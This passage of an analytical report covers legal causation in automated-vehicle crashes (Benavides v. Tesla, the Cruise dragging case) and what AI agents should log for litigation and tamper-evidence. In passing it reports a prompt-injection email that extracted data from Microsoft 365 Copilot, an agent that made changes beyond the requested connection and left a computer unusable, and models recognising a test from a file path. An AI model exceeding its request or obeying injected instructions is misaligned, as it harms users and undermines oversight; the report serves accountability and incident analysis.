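California's AB 316 removes one possible defense without creating a presumption. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The governor approved the bill in October 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

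Under this law, the vendor of an agent that deleted a customer's records cannot argue that the agent's own decision broke the causal chain between the vendor's conduct and the loss. The vendor can still argue that the previous version would have deleted the records too, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that the customer was partly at fault, because the law expressly preserves evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

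In practice, an argument about foreseeability may be hard to separate from the defense that AB 316 forbids. A developer can still testify that nobody could have predicted the model's behavior, and a jury may hear much the same message as in the forbidden defense. The law also leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged. Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

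### Whether presumptions are fair to developers

The main objection to presumptions is that companies will pay for harms they did not cause. Casey makes a related argument against stricter liability for automated vehicles, which would often make companies that were not negligent pay for human negligence. The California collision reports support this concern, because courts would usually have been wrong if they had presumed the company was at fault in every collision involving an automated vehicle.

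The EU directive, however, requires proof of more than a collision, and its supporters point to manufacturers' control of the evidence. Chambers' *Defective by Design* argues that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people those products injure. According to CMS, a large share of respondents to the EU's public consultation saw the burden of proof as an obstacle. An injured pedestrian has no say in what a company's system records or how long the company keeps those records.

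If a court presumes causation, the number of claims a company wrongly pays depends on how often it can rebut the presumption. Suppose 100 people make similar claims and a defect caused 60 of their losses, but no claimant can prove causation without the company's evidence. Under the ordinary burden of proof, all 100 lose, including the 60 harmed by the defect. If the court presumes causation and the company can't rebut it, the company pays all 100, including 40 for harm it did not cause. If good records let it defeat 30 of those 40, it wrongly pays only ten.

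The case for a presumption is strongest when the company could have kept the records or has refused to disclose them, and weaker when the only reason for it is that the technology is complicated. A careful developer may keep complete logs and still be unable to show what would have happened without the alleged defect, for example because the outcome depended on how a person would have reacted. Courts applying the last presumption in Article 10 can reduce the risk of wrongly holding such a developer liable by requiring evidence that a defect or causal link is likely, such as a high failure rate in tests of the same version.

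## How courts have handled causation in automated-driving crashes

Few lawsuits over automated driving have reached a verdict. The best documented is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which, in August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million even though the driver had admitted he wasn't looking at the road. It was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

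### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steered the car and limited its speed on that type of road to 45 mph. He then pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides died and Angulo was badly hurt.

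McGee conceded that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. His inattention was therefore a but-for cause of the crash. The parties disputed whether a defect in the car was also a but-for cause.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what the car did before the crash. McGee's light pressure on the accelerator overrode the speed limit but left the automated steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake. The car later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact, about 150 feet from the Tahoe, without indicating why. The parties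 disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

### The crash data that Tesla said it never received

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally compresses its Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Engineers can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video", which shows what the software detected and what commands it gave. The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and a diagnostic log, but said the car had never sent the snapshot. Tesla had searched its index for the ID numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and the trip, and found neither.

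The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts how the plaintiffs got the data anyway. They obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024, and both sides inspected them together that October. Tesla extracted more log data but still produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the whole snapshot from the same hardware and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted having had the data since the start of the case.

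The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to delete it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom either to enter judgment against the company or to treat the defect as proved. On April 14, 2025, Bloom refused both requests. She found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate the data, but she did not find enough evidence of bad faith. Three months before trial, the plaintiffs also had everything they had asked for, so the delay had lost them time and money but had not weakened their case. Bloom ordered Tesla to pay the fees of the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts for obtaining and analyzing the snapshot and the video. She did not base the penalty on Rule 37(e), which covers lost data, because the data had survived.

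The recovered data mattered to causation because, according to the plaintiffs, it showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. A car braking at 1 g from 62 mph stops in about 130 feet, so automatic braking at that point would have had ample room. A driver who took two seconds to respond to an alarm would have needed about 310 feet, so an alarm at the moment of detection might have been just early enough if McGee had sat up and braked at once.

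The plaintiffs could make this argument only because the police had kept the hardware for more than five years. Tesla's failed search showed that its index had no matching entry, not that the file didn't exist. A claimant should therefore try to secure the car's computer even when the manufacturer sincerely says it has handed over everything.

### The theories of cause put to the jury

Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a case summary. The jury therefore considered only defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs had three theories of defective design, which Tesla (2025) lists in the motion it filed after the verdict:

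- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual told drivers to use the automated steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road.
- The driver monitoring was too weak. It measured force on the steering wheel and did not check where the driver was looking.
- The car detected the obstacles but neither warned McGee nor braked.

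On the failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiffs argued that the manual's warnings were hard to find because Tesla supplied the manual only on the touchscreen, and that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing contradicted the warnings. The marketing included a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. McGee had not read the manual, and no evidence showed that he had seen the video, so this claim had a weaker causal link to the crash than the design claims.

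The evidence on driver monitoring was more specific to McGee. If a driver ignored three warnings to hold the wheel, Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot back on, on average within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

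The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, said Tesla should have suspended drivers for a week after a strikeout, which would have made Autopilot unavailable for the rest of McGee's trip. Tesla objected that McGee's earlier strikeouts would have happened at different times under such a rule, so nobody could say whether he would have been suspended that day. Bloom called this argument persuasive but thought it affected the weight of Moore's opinion, not whether the jury could hear it. She reasoned that either the threat of suspension would have made McGee more careful, or he would have kept misusing Autopilot and been much more likely to be suspended that day.

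A third possibility was that McGee would have reached for his phone even if he had been driving without Autopilot. Moore and the plaintiffs' other main expert, Mary Cummings, both conceded that this was possible. Drivers without Autopilot also run the stop sign at that intersection. Moore replied that someone who has to steer is likely to pay more attention, because the car will otherwise drift out of its lane.

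That is a sensible inference, but the experts had little data to support it. Moore's "empirical study" of suspensions consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Cummings knew of no study showing that people using Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. A driving simulator experiment comparing volunteers with and without automated steering would have been better evidence.

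Bloom nevertheless let the jury hear the theory, because an engineer may rely on experience and need not rule out every alternative. She also noted that Tesla itself had since introduced a week-long suspension. Rule 407 doesn't bar a judge from considering a later change like this when deciding whether an expert's reasoning is sound.

Two of Moore's other opinions failed this review, and Bloom excluded them. Moore said that Tesla had trained its customers poorly and that releasing unfinished "beta" software was dangerous, but he did not explain what training would have made this crash less likely or how the beta label related to any particular risk.

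### Tesla's crash tests

Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tried to show that no car of the time would have avoided the collision. He ran three groups of tests:

- In daylight, cars approached the rear of a dummy vehicle in their own lane at 25 mph.
- At night, cars approached the side of a dummy vehicle or a 2010 Tahoe at about 60 mph, and the driver steered away 141 feet before it.
- At night, cars approached a black 2010 Tahoe at McGee's speed, on a track with copies of the stop sign, the road signs and the flashing light.

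Bloom excluded the daylight tests because they were too unlike the crash, but she admitted the night tests. Tesla said in its motion that none of the top-rated 2019 cars it tested could have avoided the collision.

One potentially important difference between the tests and the crash was that Harrington left the test cars' driver-assistance systems off, on the theory that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs said Autopilot had still been on. Bloom left that dispute to the jury, which had to resolve it before judging whether the tests reproduced what the car had been doing.

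Even if the tests were accurate, they were relevant only to the theory about braking. They could not show what McGee would have done if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road or if he had been suspended from using it. Tesla's repeated argument that no car in 2019 would have stopped also addresses only that theory, because if the car had prevented McGee from turning on Autopilot, it would not have had to stop by itself.

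### What the 33% share means

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla owes him $23.1 million. Tesla owes Benavides's estate $19.5 million, which implies total losses of about $59 million. Together these amounts total $42.6 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brings Tesla's total to about $243 million.

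The 33% is the share of responsibility the jurors assigned to Tesla, not the probability that a defect caused the crash. If they had thought that probability was only 33%, Tesla should have paid nothing, because 33% falls short of the civil standard. The jurors had to decide that a defect was probably a substantial factor in causing the harm before they divided responsibility between Tesla and McGee. Tesla and McGee could both be but-for causes of the whole loss, so the division reflects a judgment about blame that rerunning the software could not have produced.

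The effect of dividing fault depends on the jurisdiction. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share. Under the EU's new product liability directive, McGee's negligence would not reduce Tesla's liability, so Tesla would owe the victims their full losses of about $129 million. In California, each defendant at fault can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering.

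### The February 2026 ruling and the appeal

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). After the trial, it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a ruling made public on February 20, 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

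Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, in case No. 26-10858. By July 2026, Tesla had filed its opening brief, and business groups had filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three missing features were not standard in 2019, so ordinary consumers would not have expected them. It adds that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane might also brake for nonexistent hazards and cause a rear-end collision. It also argues that punishing Tesla for omitting such features would discourage manufacturers from developing new safety technology.

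The plaintiffs had answered most of this in the district court. They pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. The NTSB had also asked manufacturers in 2017 to limit automation to the conditions it was designed for, which suggested that such limits were technically feasible. Tesla replied that Super Cruise needed tighter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It said more than 70 models had driver assistance without any such restriction.

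Common practice is relevant to what consumers expect, but it is weak evidence about causation, because a restriction that only one manufacturer used could still have prevented this crash. Florida law also helped the plaintiffs. A claimant there can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and does not have to meet the Restatement's requirement of proving that a reasonable alternative design existed.

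Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause because he had kept his foot on the accelerator and ignored the road. The plaintiffs replied that his carelessness was a foreseeable result of a design that encouraged drivers to rely on the car too much. Bloom had accepted before trial that a jury could find both McGee and Tesla responsible. McGee had testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle but knew he remained responsible for driving safely.

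Tesla also argued that evidence about the missing snapshot had prejudiced the jury. Three witnesses testified only about that subject. Bloom eventually ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Cummings later told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. That is only a witness's opinion, but Tesla's complaint has some merit because Bloom had found no bad faith, and a company can mislay data whether or not its car is defective.

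The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla, but it challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that Florida law doesn't allow them when a carmaker met industry standards, tried to reduce misuse, and was less to blame than someone else. It relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla over another Autopilot crash.

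The division of fault also affects the dispute over punitive damages. Tesla says that Florida caps them at three times the compensation it owes. Its share is $42.6 million, so the cap would be about $128 million, below the $200 million award. If the cap were based on the victims' full losses, it would be about $387 million and would not reduce the award. Tesla and the foundation also argue that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the same amount as the compensation. If the appeals court changed only the punitive damages, the jury's finding on causation would stand.

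### Whether the verdict depended on explaining the software

Nobody established exactly why the car failed to brake. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. The plaintiffs blamed the complex algorithms that connect the two systems. Moore thought the likely reasons included the angle of the Tahoe, the lighting and the car's speed. Tesla said a "shadow mode" had detected the Tahoe. This mode collects data for developing future features and can't control the car.

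If Tesla's account is right, the software worked as designed, but the plaintiffs could still argue that the design was unsafe. Their other two theories didn't require them to explain the braking. Like the safeguard claims against Toyota, these theories were about what the car should have prevented. One concerned the use of automation on an unsuitable road, and the other concerned its continued use by a driver with 23 strikeouts.

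The plaintiffs still faced the problem of reproducing behavior, because their argument depended on what McGee would have done rather than what the software would have done. With access to the right version of the software, an expert could have tested whether a lower braking threshold would have stopped the car. No comparable test could show whether a week's suspension would have kept McGee watching the road, so the jurors had to infer the answer from his past conduct.

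It is also uncertain which theory persuaded the jurors. Tesla argued that the record does not show the basis of the verdict, so the court must order a new trial if the evidence for any one of the four theories was insufficient. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, the plaintiffs could lose their verdict because their braking theory was weak, even if the driver-monitoring evidence alone would have supported the verdict. Claimants with several theories should consider asking for a verdict form that requires the jury to answer separately for each.

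### The California trials that Tesla won

Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu said her Model S swerved into a curb on a Los Angeles street in 2019 while Autopilot was on, and that the airbag then broke her jaw. Tesla pointed out that the manual told drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets. The jury found for Tesla in April 2023. Jurors told Reuters afterward that the company had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

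Micah Lee died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Two passengers were seriously injured. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the road, and cited a 2017 Tesla safety analysis that had considered incorrect steering commands. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the jury voted 9–3 that the car did not have a manufacturing defect.

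The safety analysis was evidence of general causation, since it showed that Tesla's engineers had considered this type of failure possible. To prove specific causation, the plaintiffs also had to show that Autopilot was steering at the time and gave the wrong command. The *Benavides* plaintiffs had an easier task because everyone agreed that the automated steering was on, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove that it malfunctioned.

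The cases also involved different kinds of victims. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had been drinking, and that *Benavides* was the first with a third-party victim. A jury that thinks a driver was mostly to blame may be reluctant to compensate that driver, but Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car. We therefore can't attribute the difference in outcomes to the causal evidence alone.

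### Cruise and two successive causes

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The human driver fled.

Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The engineers found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track her after the impact. An attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

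The human driver's mistake was a but-for cause of all the woman's injuries, because she would not otherwise have been in front of the Cruise car. The car's attempt to pull over was a but-for cause only of the injuries from the dragging. If doctors could separate those from the earlier injuries, a court could make Cruise pay for them even if its car could not have avoided hitting her. If they couldn't, a jury would have to divide responsibility for the combined harm.

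California's rules on shared fault would then matter, because the other driver had disappeared. Suppose the combined harm was $2 million in medical costs and lost income and $10 million in pain and suffering, and the jury assigned 40% of the fault to Cruise. Cruise could have to pay the full $2 million plus 40% of the $10 million, or $6 million in total. The woman could recover the other $6 million only from the driver who fled.

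The case also shows how an incomplete recording can hide a cause. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended with the initial stop, but Cruise said it had played the full video. The review found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging, and that Cruise employees had not told them about it. Someone who saw only the first part would reasonably have blamed the human driver for everything.

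The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA and agreed in 2024 to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case that November, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. It settled with the woman for a reported $8 million to $12 million, so no court ruled on how to divide her injuries between the two causes.

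### What settlements conceal

The family of Walter Huang, the driver killed in Mountain View in 2018, settled with Tesla for a confidential amount in April 2024, just before their trial was due to start. The NTSB had included both Autopilot's steering and Huang's phone game in the probable cause, and a jury would have had to weigh one against the other. In September 2025, a month after the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla settled two more lawsuits over 2019 crashes in California. One concerned Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his father's pickup.

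Uber settled with relatives of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed in Tempe, within two weeks of her death. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The plea is weak evidence about whether Uber's software was defective, because a criminal case against one person doesn't divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to a death.

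When a case settles, expert reports, internal documents and test results may never become part of the court record, so the next claimant has to obtain them again. Verdicts are also a biased sample of these cases, because a company has the strongest reason to settle when its own data would help the claimant. The disputes that reach a jury may therefore be those with weaker or more ambiguous evidence.

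| Case | Data available | Theory of cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Video, logs and the recovered snapshot | Use on unsuitable roads, weak driver monitoring, no alarm or braking, poor warnings | $243 million verdict; Tesla 33% at fault; appealed |
| Hsu (Los Angeles) | Driver's account of Autopilot swerving | Autopilot and the airbag were defective | Verdict for Tesla, 2023 |
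| Lee (east of Los Angeles) | No clear proof that Autopilot was on; internal safety analysis | Autopilot gave a wrong steering command | Verdict for Tesla, 2023 |
| Huang (Mountain View) | Speed, steering and hands-on-wheel data; phone records | Autopilot steered out of the lane while the driver was distracted | Confidential settlement, 2024 |
| Herzberg (Tempe) | Detailed logs of what the software detected | Poor tracking, delayed braking and an inattentive safety driver | Confidential settlement, 2018; driver's guilty plea, 2023 |
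| Cruise (San Francisco) | Logs and full video, not fully disclosed at first | Human driver's impact, then the robotaxi's attempt to pull over | Settlement and penalties |

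## Deciding what an AI agent must record

After a car crash, investigators have to rely on the data that the manufacturer decided years earlier to store. Companies that build and use AI agents are now deciding what to record, and they can base that decision on what a court would ask. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what developers should keep so that investigators can find an incident's causes. It looks for causes in the system itself, its surroundings, and observable errors such as overlooking a warning.

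They aim to prevent the next incident. A court also has to decide who authorized the action and whether the loss would have happened without the alleged defect, so a record meant for litigation needs additional fields.

| Question | Fields to record | What is hard to prove without them |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | Every model input exactly as received, each tool's full reply, and anything removed or summarized in between | Whether the agent ignored a warning or never received it |
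| Which version acted? | Hashes or dated names of the weights and code, hidden instructions, filters, sampling settings, chip type and software versions | That the expert tested the right system |
| What did it do? | Every output, tool call and message between agents, with times and the resulting changes | Which action caused the loss, and whose it was |
| Who authorized it? | The original request, the permissions and credentials in force, and each human approval | Whether anyone had agreed to the action |
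| What would have happened otherwise? | Random seed and generator position, token probabilities, a restorable copy of the environment, and a sample of uneventful runs | Whether the alleged defect made a difference |

### What the agent saw

The code around an agent's model, called scaffolding, combines the hidden instructions, the user's request and the tools' replies before passing them to the model, and it may shorten or drop some of them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never sees all the error messages. An operator who had logged only the tool's output would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the missing messages. The log therefore needs to include both what each tool returned and what the scaffolding passed on.

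*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because several components supply its inputs. The paper also examines a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers, and reports errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's written policy; eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those 25 tasks, the average share that agents completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Someone with only the agents' actions and scores would have counted these flaws as the agents' mistakes. In a lawsuit, an expert would similarly need the company's policy and the contents of its database to tell the agent's errors from the company's.

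The log should also include error messages. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) mentions a safety test whose error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". The models could tell from the path that they were in a test, and researchers noticed this only later.

For some claims, a partial record is enough. In 2025, researchers found that an attacker could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Microsoft's filters had stopped neither the malicious email nor the leak. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. A victim who blamed the filters would not need to know which. But to prove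 that a better filter would have worked, an expert would need the email exactly as the filter received it.

### Which version acted

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer supplies with every conversation. A log that named only the model would not have revealed the change. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact versions of the model and the system, along with settings such as the temperature and random seed. They also want developers to keep a history of changes to the training data, training methods and scaffolding.

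A business that rents a model can record its own instructions but usually can't see the vendor's. Its contract could require the vendor to attach an identifier to each answer and keep the matching configuration record, including the details needed for deterministic replay. The identifier takes up a few bytes and reveals no secrets. If the business later sues, it can ask the court to order the vendor to produce the matching record.

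### What it did

A log should record a command's effects as well as the command itself, because the same command can have different effects on different days. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. For a deletion, the log should list the deleted records. Ezell and colleagues also warn that screenshots of an agent's browser can miss earlier events, such as the user or the agent accepting a website's terms in a previous session.

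The scaffolding should write one log entry before it carries out a command and another when the result arrives, so that the first entry survives if the agent crashes in between. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before analyzing their logs. That makes sense in research on typical behavior, but a lawsuit may concern a run that stopped halfway through moving a company's files.

When several agents share the work, the log should record each message's sender, recipient and time of receipt, and the earlier messages that prompted it. Otherwise an expert may be unable to tell whether one agent acted on another's instruction or had already decided to act. The log should also include any available chain of thought from the model, as a source of hypotheses to test.

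### Who authorized it

An AI agent can have permission to do much more than its user asks for. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network and walked away. The agent made changes that left the computer unusable. Its permissions allowed the changes, but he had asked only for a connection. A log that recorded the permissions but not the request would have made the changes look authorized.

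The log should also record how the agent got its access. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between credentials from the user, credentials from the developer and an account the agent created itself. If one agent delegates work to another, the log should record the human request that led to the work and any limits on that request.

The record of a human approval should include more than a name and a time. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging how people and AI systems work together, argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures of delegation and oversight. If an employee approved a mass deletion, the log should also contain the text on the approval screen and the employee's response time. If the employee took half a second to approve a request to "clean up duplicates", the approval is weak evidence that they agreed to delete every order.

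### What would have happened otherwise

A log alone cannot establish causation. Kirgis and colleagues advise researchers not to draw causal conclusions from logs without an experiment or something close to one. For example, agents that write long plans may fail more often only because they write them for harder jobs. The log must therefore preserve enough for an expert to run such an experiment later.

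A nightly backup and the database's own list of changes are normally enough to recreate the database as it was at any moment during the day, so the operator doesn't need to copy the whole environment at every step. The record must also include the random number generator's position, because leaving it out spoiled some of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored runs.

An operator should also keep a random sample of runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 18 of 20 runs that ended in a deletion involved a very long customer message. If 90% of all runs involved one, this is no evidence that long messages make deletions more likely. An operator who saved only the failures could not work out how common long messages were overall.

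### Storing a 2,000-step run

The simplest way to record what an agent saw is to save its whole context, the text that the model receives, at every step. If a run has 2,000 steps and a context of 50,000 tokens at 4 bytes each, the log takes up 2,000 × 50,000 × 4 bytes = 400 MB. But each context largely repeats the one before. If each step adds 1,000 new tokens, saving only those takes 2,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 8 MB.

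The smaller log should also list which stretches of text the context contained at each step. The run produces two million new tokens, so the scaffolding must repeatedly drop or summarize old text to keep the context within 50,000. An instruction never to delete records might be in the context at step 10 and gone by step 1,500. At 50 bytes a step, the list adds 100 KB. A hash of each full context adds another 64 KB and lets an expert check that a reconstructed context is exact.

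Token probabilities can take up far more space. Suppose that the model wrote 300 of the 1,000 new tokens at each step, or 600,000 in all:

- The probability of each token it chose takes 2.4 MB, at 4 bytes each.
- The 20 likeliest alternatives at each point take 96 MB, at 8 bytes each.
- The probabilities of all 100,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary take 120 GB, at 2 bytes each.

A reasonable compromise is to record the probability of every chosen token, but the 20 alternatives only for commands. The random seed takes almost no space, but it helps only an expert who can run the same model in the same way, while recorded probabilities remain useful after the model is no longer available.

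For an operator with 10,000 such runs a day, six months of 8 MB logs take up about 15 TB. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $290 a month, compared with about $14,600 for the 400 MB version. Cost is therefore a weak reason to discard a text agent's inputs. It is a stronger reason when an agent works from screenshots, because 2,000 images of 500 KB each add 1 GB to every run. The operator could keep only the screenshots taken before and after actions that change something.

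### How chained hashes and outside timestamps reveal tampering

A company with a complete log could still edit it before handing it over. Chained hashes make such edits detectable:

1. The recorder computes a hash of the first entry.
2. It computes the hash of each later entry from that entry and the previous hash together.
3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to an outside timestamp service, which signs the hash with the time and returns it.
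4. After an incident, an expert recomputes the chain from the log and compares it with the signed hashes.

A toy example shows how the chain works. Let each hash be the last two digits of 7 × the previous hash + the entry, starting from 1. The entries 12, 30 and 45 give the hashes 19, 63 and 86. If someone changes the 30 to 31, the hashes become 19, 64 and 93. If someone removes the 30, the last hash becomes 78. In both cases, the last hash no longer matches the signed 86. A forger who changed the 30 to 31 could defeat this toy by also changing the last entry to 38, which brings the last hash back to 86. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

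The outside service is essential because the company could otherwise edit an entry and recompute every later hash. The service receives only the hash, so it can't read the log. The company can still rewrite anything logged since the last signature, so the scaffolding could wait for a signature before carrying out dangerous commands. If AllRide had timestamped its code this way, WeRide's expert could have checked whether the version AllRide handed over already existed when AllRide made the video.

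A related structure, the Merkle tree, lets a company prove that one entry belongs to the log without disclosing the others. The company hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For a log of 2,000 entries, it discloses the entry and 11 hashes, because 11 rounds of pairing can cover up to 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries. Audita, the system for auditing groups of agents, links these roots in a chain. Du and Chen propose that the machine's vendor, the algorithm's supplier, the factory's operator, the insurer and the regulator should all hold the same root, so that none of them can replace it without the others noticing.

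These methods prove that an entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that it was true. If the scaffolding recorded "user approved" when the user had not, the false entry would still get a valid signature. The methods also don't reveal an event that nobody logged, because the chain continues from the last entry to the next. Du and Chen acknowledge that an auditor who has only the record can't see influence that bypassed it, such as an instruction given outside the message system. A company could also keep two chains and produce the more flattering one, unless the timestamp service accepts only one numbered chain for each agent.

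Independent records can expose some of these omissions. If the database received 41 commands from the agent's account and the agent's log contains 40, the log is missing one. An agent can also write an entry every minute while idle, so a gap shows that the recorder was off. If someone deletes an entry, the chain shows that an entry is missing but not what it said. Audita treats the missing entry as uncertainty about who was responsible, so deleting it never clears anyone of responsibility.

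### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, identify substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Article 12 lists specific fields for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. Such a system must record when each use began and ended, the database it searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. But if the system failed to recognize someone, the log need not contain the image, because there was no match.

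The Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system and the organization that uses it to each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*; European Commission, *Article 26*).

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems covered by EU product safety law. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, the logging duties for product-related systems may also shrink where other EU law gives equivalent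 protection. Industrial robots and other machinery will have their own version of the duties by August 2028.

An agent that tidies a company's order records is probably not high-risk, so the Act would not require it to keep a log. Even a high-risk agent might comply by logging only times, users and errors. That log would prove that the agent was running when the records disappeared, but an expert could not use it to rerun the agent or find out what it had read.

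### The ISO logging standard

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. ISO, the international standards body, is preparing one on AI logging, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) is the draft for European use. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft requires logs to include error codes, their severity, failed operations, recovery attempts, times and the components involved. It doesn't impose a fixed format. A second draft, the European standard EN 18229-1, refers to it and is meant to help companies show that they comply with the Act. Neither was final as of June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

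These fields suit software that breaks down, but a database that correctly carries out an agent's mistaken deletion produces no error code to record. The draft also treats a user's request and its outcome as events to log. A log might therefore show that someone asked for a cleanup and that the agent finished it, but a claimant would still lack the text that led the agent to delete everything.

According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a good reason to save an agent's complete inputs and outputs instead of selected events, because an expert can then decide what was relevant once harm has occurred.

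### Vehicle recorders in the UN, EU and Chinese rules

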